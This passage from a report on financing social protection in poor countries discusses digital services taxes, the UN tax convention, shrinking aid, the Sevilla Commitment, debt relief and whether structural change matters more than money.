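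Voters may also reject higher taxes if they doubt that they will benefit. In June 2024, Kenya's government proposed tax increases, partly to cope with its debt. Protesters stormed parliament, dozens of people died over the following weeks, and President William Ruto withdrew the bill.

Ending fuel subsidies is another option. Selling fuel below cost takes up an average of 1.2 per cent of GDP in low- and middle-income countries. Charging for the pollution as well could raise far more, because the damage equals 9.8 per cent of GDP. The ILO researchers find that the two measures together would more than pay for basic protection in lower-middle-income countries. In low-income countries, where people burn little fuel, these measures would cover almost none of the need.

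### Taxing technology companies where their users are

In its foreword, UN DESA calls for international cooperation on fair taxation, and the dispute over digital services taxes shows how hard that is. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office. An online marketplace can earn millions from Kenyan shoppers without a base there. A digital services tax avoids this problem by charging a small percentage of the revenue a large company earns from users in the country, wherever it books its profits.

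More than a dozen countries have introduced digital services taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Britain charges 2 per cent and raised roughly £800 million in 2024–25, less than a thousandth of its tax revenue. France charges 3 per cent and raised around €750 million in 2024. A poor country would raise much less. If technology companies earn $100 million from users in an economy of $20 billion, a 3 per cent tax brings in $3 million. The ILO's five cash benefits would cost that economy $460 million, based on the average share of GDP for lower-middle-income countries.

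A tax on revenue also falls hardest on companies with low profit margins. A 3 per cent tax takes a tenth of the profit of a company that makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, but half the profit of one that makes 6 cents. Companies can pass the tax on, as Google and Amazon did in Britain by raising fees for advertisers and sellers. Most of these taxes cover advertising, marketplaces and social media, so they would miss much of what AI companies earn from subscriptions.

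The United States objects that the taxes single out American firms, because the size limits exempt nearly everyone else. In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax. His legal power to do so is doubtful. The Supreme Court struck down many of his tariffs in February, and the law he turned to next allows at most 15 per cent for 150 days. But threats can work without a tariff, as when Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks.

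The European Union now faces the same pressure. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, has included a 3 per cent digital services tax in his draft budget for 2028 to 2034 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*). The US State Department rejects any EU-wide tax of this kind, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, also opposes it (Kitson, 2026, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*). Any member state can block a new source of EU revenue.

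Developing countries hope for more from a UN tax convention, because a common rule would be harder to retaliate against than one country's tax. Negotiators have drafted the convention and two protocols, one on services sold across borders and one on tax disputes. They met in Nairobi from 30 November 2026 for the sixth of nine planned sessions, and the final texts are due at the General Assembly in September 2027, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). The United States walked out of the process in February 2025.

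The United Nations' *Co-Lead’s Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), a January draft of the UN tax convention, would recognise countries' right to tax part of a company's income if it has customers there, even if it has no offices there. It leaves open how large that part is. In Nairobi, negotiators argued about how binding the promises should be. African countries wanted governments to "adopt" rather than "explore" measures against harmful tax practices, and Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria resisted, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account of the talks by campaigners at the Tax Justice Network. In *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, the Center for Economic and Social Rights argues that the revised draft of 16 November left several of the most important questions open.

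The services protocol could matter for AI. If Ghana put a 5 per cent tax on the $40,000 a year that the Ghanaian insurer pays for foreign software and computing, $2,000 would stay in the country, unless the supplier raised its price to compensate. More than 100 campaign groups and trade unions worry that the two protocols rely too much on existing treaties and could lock countries into them, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). Any treaty will bind only the countries that join it, and for now these do not seem to include the country where most of the companies concerned are based.

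### Aid and the Sevilla Commitment

The ILO researchers conclude that low-income countries cannot avoid relying on aid. The aid these countries receive would have to more than triple and go entirely to social protection. In January 2025, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty put the poorest countries' gap at $308.5 billion a year in *Financing social protection floors* (De Schutter, 2025). That is about one and a half times all official aid in the world, and he argued that rich countries could afford it.

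Since then aid has shrunk. The OECD's official count was about $212 billion in 2024. The United States closed its aid agency in 2025, and Britain, France and Germany also made cuts. EconoTimes' *Developing Countries Face Debt Crisis as Foreign Aid Falls 23%* (2026) reports a 23 per cent drop. If the drop is from the 2024 level, roughly $165 billion is left, depending on exchange rates, and the gap is now nearly twice as large as all aid. Rich countries have long promised to give 0.7 per cent of their national income, which would be about $450 billion at 2024 incomes, so De Schutter is right that the money exists. But only five countries kept the promise in 2023.

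Governments renewed it in the Sevilla Commitment, which they adopted at a UN conference in Spain in mid-2025 after the United States had withdrawn. They also agreed to help countries raise taxes to at least 15 per cent of GDP, backed tripling the amount development banks can lend, and promised a forum where borrowing countries could share their experience. They promised support to countries that want to extend social protection by two percentage points of their population a year. Worldwide, coverage grew by only about 1.2 points a year between 2015 and 2023.

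Like the Doha declaration, the Sevilla Commitment is not legally binding, and its record so far is poor. Aid has fallen, and the poorest borrowers pay private lenders more than before. However, in 2025 developing countries received $45 billion more in new long-term loans than they paid on old ones, after a net outflow of $118 billion in 2024. Much of this improvement came from private lenders, whose interest rates the poorest countries can least afford.

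### Debt relief and the lenders

Cancelling debt can work faster than a new tax because it frees money that a government already collects. The largest attempt began in 1996, when the IMF and World Bank set up an initiative for heavily indebted poor countries. Together with a later scheme, it gave 37 countries more than $100 billion in relief, and their debt payments fell by about 1.5 per cent of GDP between 2001 and 2015.

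Debt relief is harder to arrange now because governments owe money to more kinds of lender, including China and thousands of bondholders. Suppose a government owes two lenders $50 million each and can repay only $70 million. If the first lender cancels $30 million, the second gets its full $50 million, so each waits for the other to cancel first. Zambia stopped paying in November 2020 and took until 2024 to reach a deal with its bondholders. The IMF still rates it at high risk of debt distress.

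Guterres also wants international lenders to represent developing countries better. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes at the IMF, enough to block major decisions, while Africa's 54 countries together have roughly 7 per cent. Similar shares also determine how much money countries get. When the IMF created $650 billion in reserves for its members in 2021, low-income countries received about $21 billion, although they needed it most.

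Some of the reforms campaigners want would do little for the poorest countries. The extra interest the IMF charges on very large loans will cost developing countries an estimated $5.2 billion between 2025 and 2030, according to CEPR's *The cost of debt in a time of overlapping crises*. But the biggest payers are countries such as Argentina and Ukraine. Low-income countries mostly borrow from a separate IMF fund that does not add this charge. Their problem is that old loans are falling due faster than new ones arrive, and in 2026 a record share of these countries repaid the IMF more than they received, according to the Center for Global Development's *As Other Financing Retreats*.

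More money for IDA would probably help most. IDA can borrow cheaply against its own assets, so each dollar of aid it receives supports about four dollars of spending. In December 2024, donors pledged $23.7 billion, which was enough for $100 billion in grants and cheap loans over three years.

### Whether money is the real obstacle

Fadhel Kaboub, an economist who advises UN DESA, thinks extra finance alone cannot solve the problem. In *The SDGs need more than financing. They need structural transformation*, Kaboub (2026) traces most developing countries' foreign debt to three deficits: they import too much food, too much energy, and manufactured goods worth far more than the raw materials they export. A country that exports $8 billion of goods a year and imports $10 billion has to find the other $2 billion in foreign currency. Money sent home by emigrants may cover some of it, but the country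 often borrows the rest, so cancelling its old debt does not stop new debt from growing.

He therefore wants countries to invest in their own farming and renewable energy, and to build up industry with their neighbours. The foreword to UN DESA's report also calls for technology transfer. Ethiopia took a similar step in 2024 when it banned imports of petrol and diesel cars, because it has plenty of hydropower but has to buy its fuel abroad. But producing more at home is not always cheaper, and South Korea grew rich while importing nearly all its energy. It had exports that other countries wanted, so its case fits Kaboub's third deficit better than his first two.

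Other economists put more weight on how governments spend. In 2013 and 2014, state-owned companies in Mozambique secretly borrowed more than $1 billion, supposedly for tuna boats and coastal patrols, and much of the money was lost to bribes and inflated prices. When the loans became public in 2016, donors suspended support and the currency collapsed. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that Ugandan schools received only 13 per cent of a government grant meant for them in the early 1990s. The share rose to over 80 per cent after newspapers began publishing how much the government had sent each district.

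Four of the nine countries now in debt distress (Ethiopia, Malawi, the Republic of Congo, and São Tomé and Príncipe) had large debts cancelled under the earlier initiative. Kaboub could argue that they still export cheap goods and import expensive ones, and his critics could argue that they borrowed carelessly again. Both are probably right, since a country that depends on one or two commodities gets into trouble sooner when its government borrows badly.

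But better government cannot make up for very low incomes. Even an honest state that collects 15 per cent of $900 per person has only $135 a year to spend on each inhabitant, for schools, clinics, roads and pensions combined. In lower-middle-income countries, the ILO's five cash benefits would cost 2.3 per cent of GDP, so whether a government can afford them could depend on how it spends its money. A finance minister there who says the country cannot afford a child benefit should have to show how much it spends on petrol subsidies.
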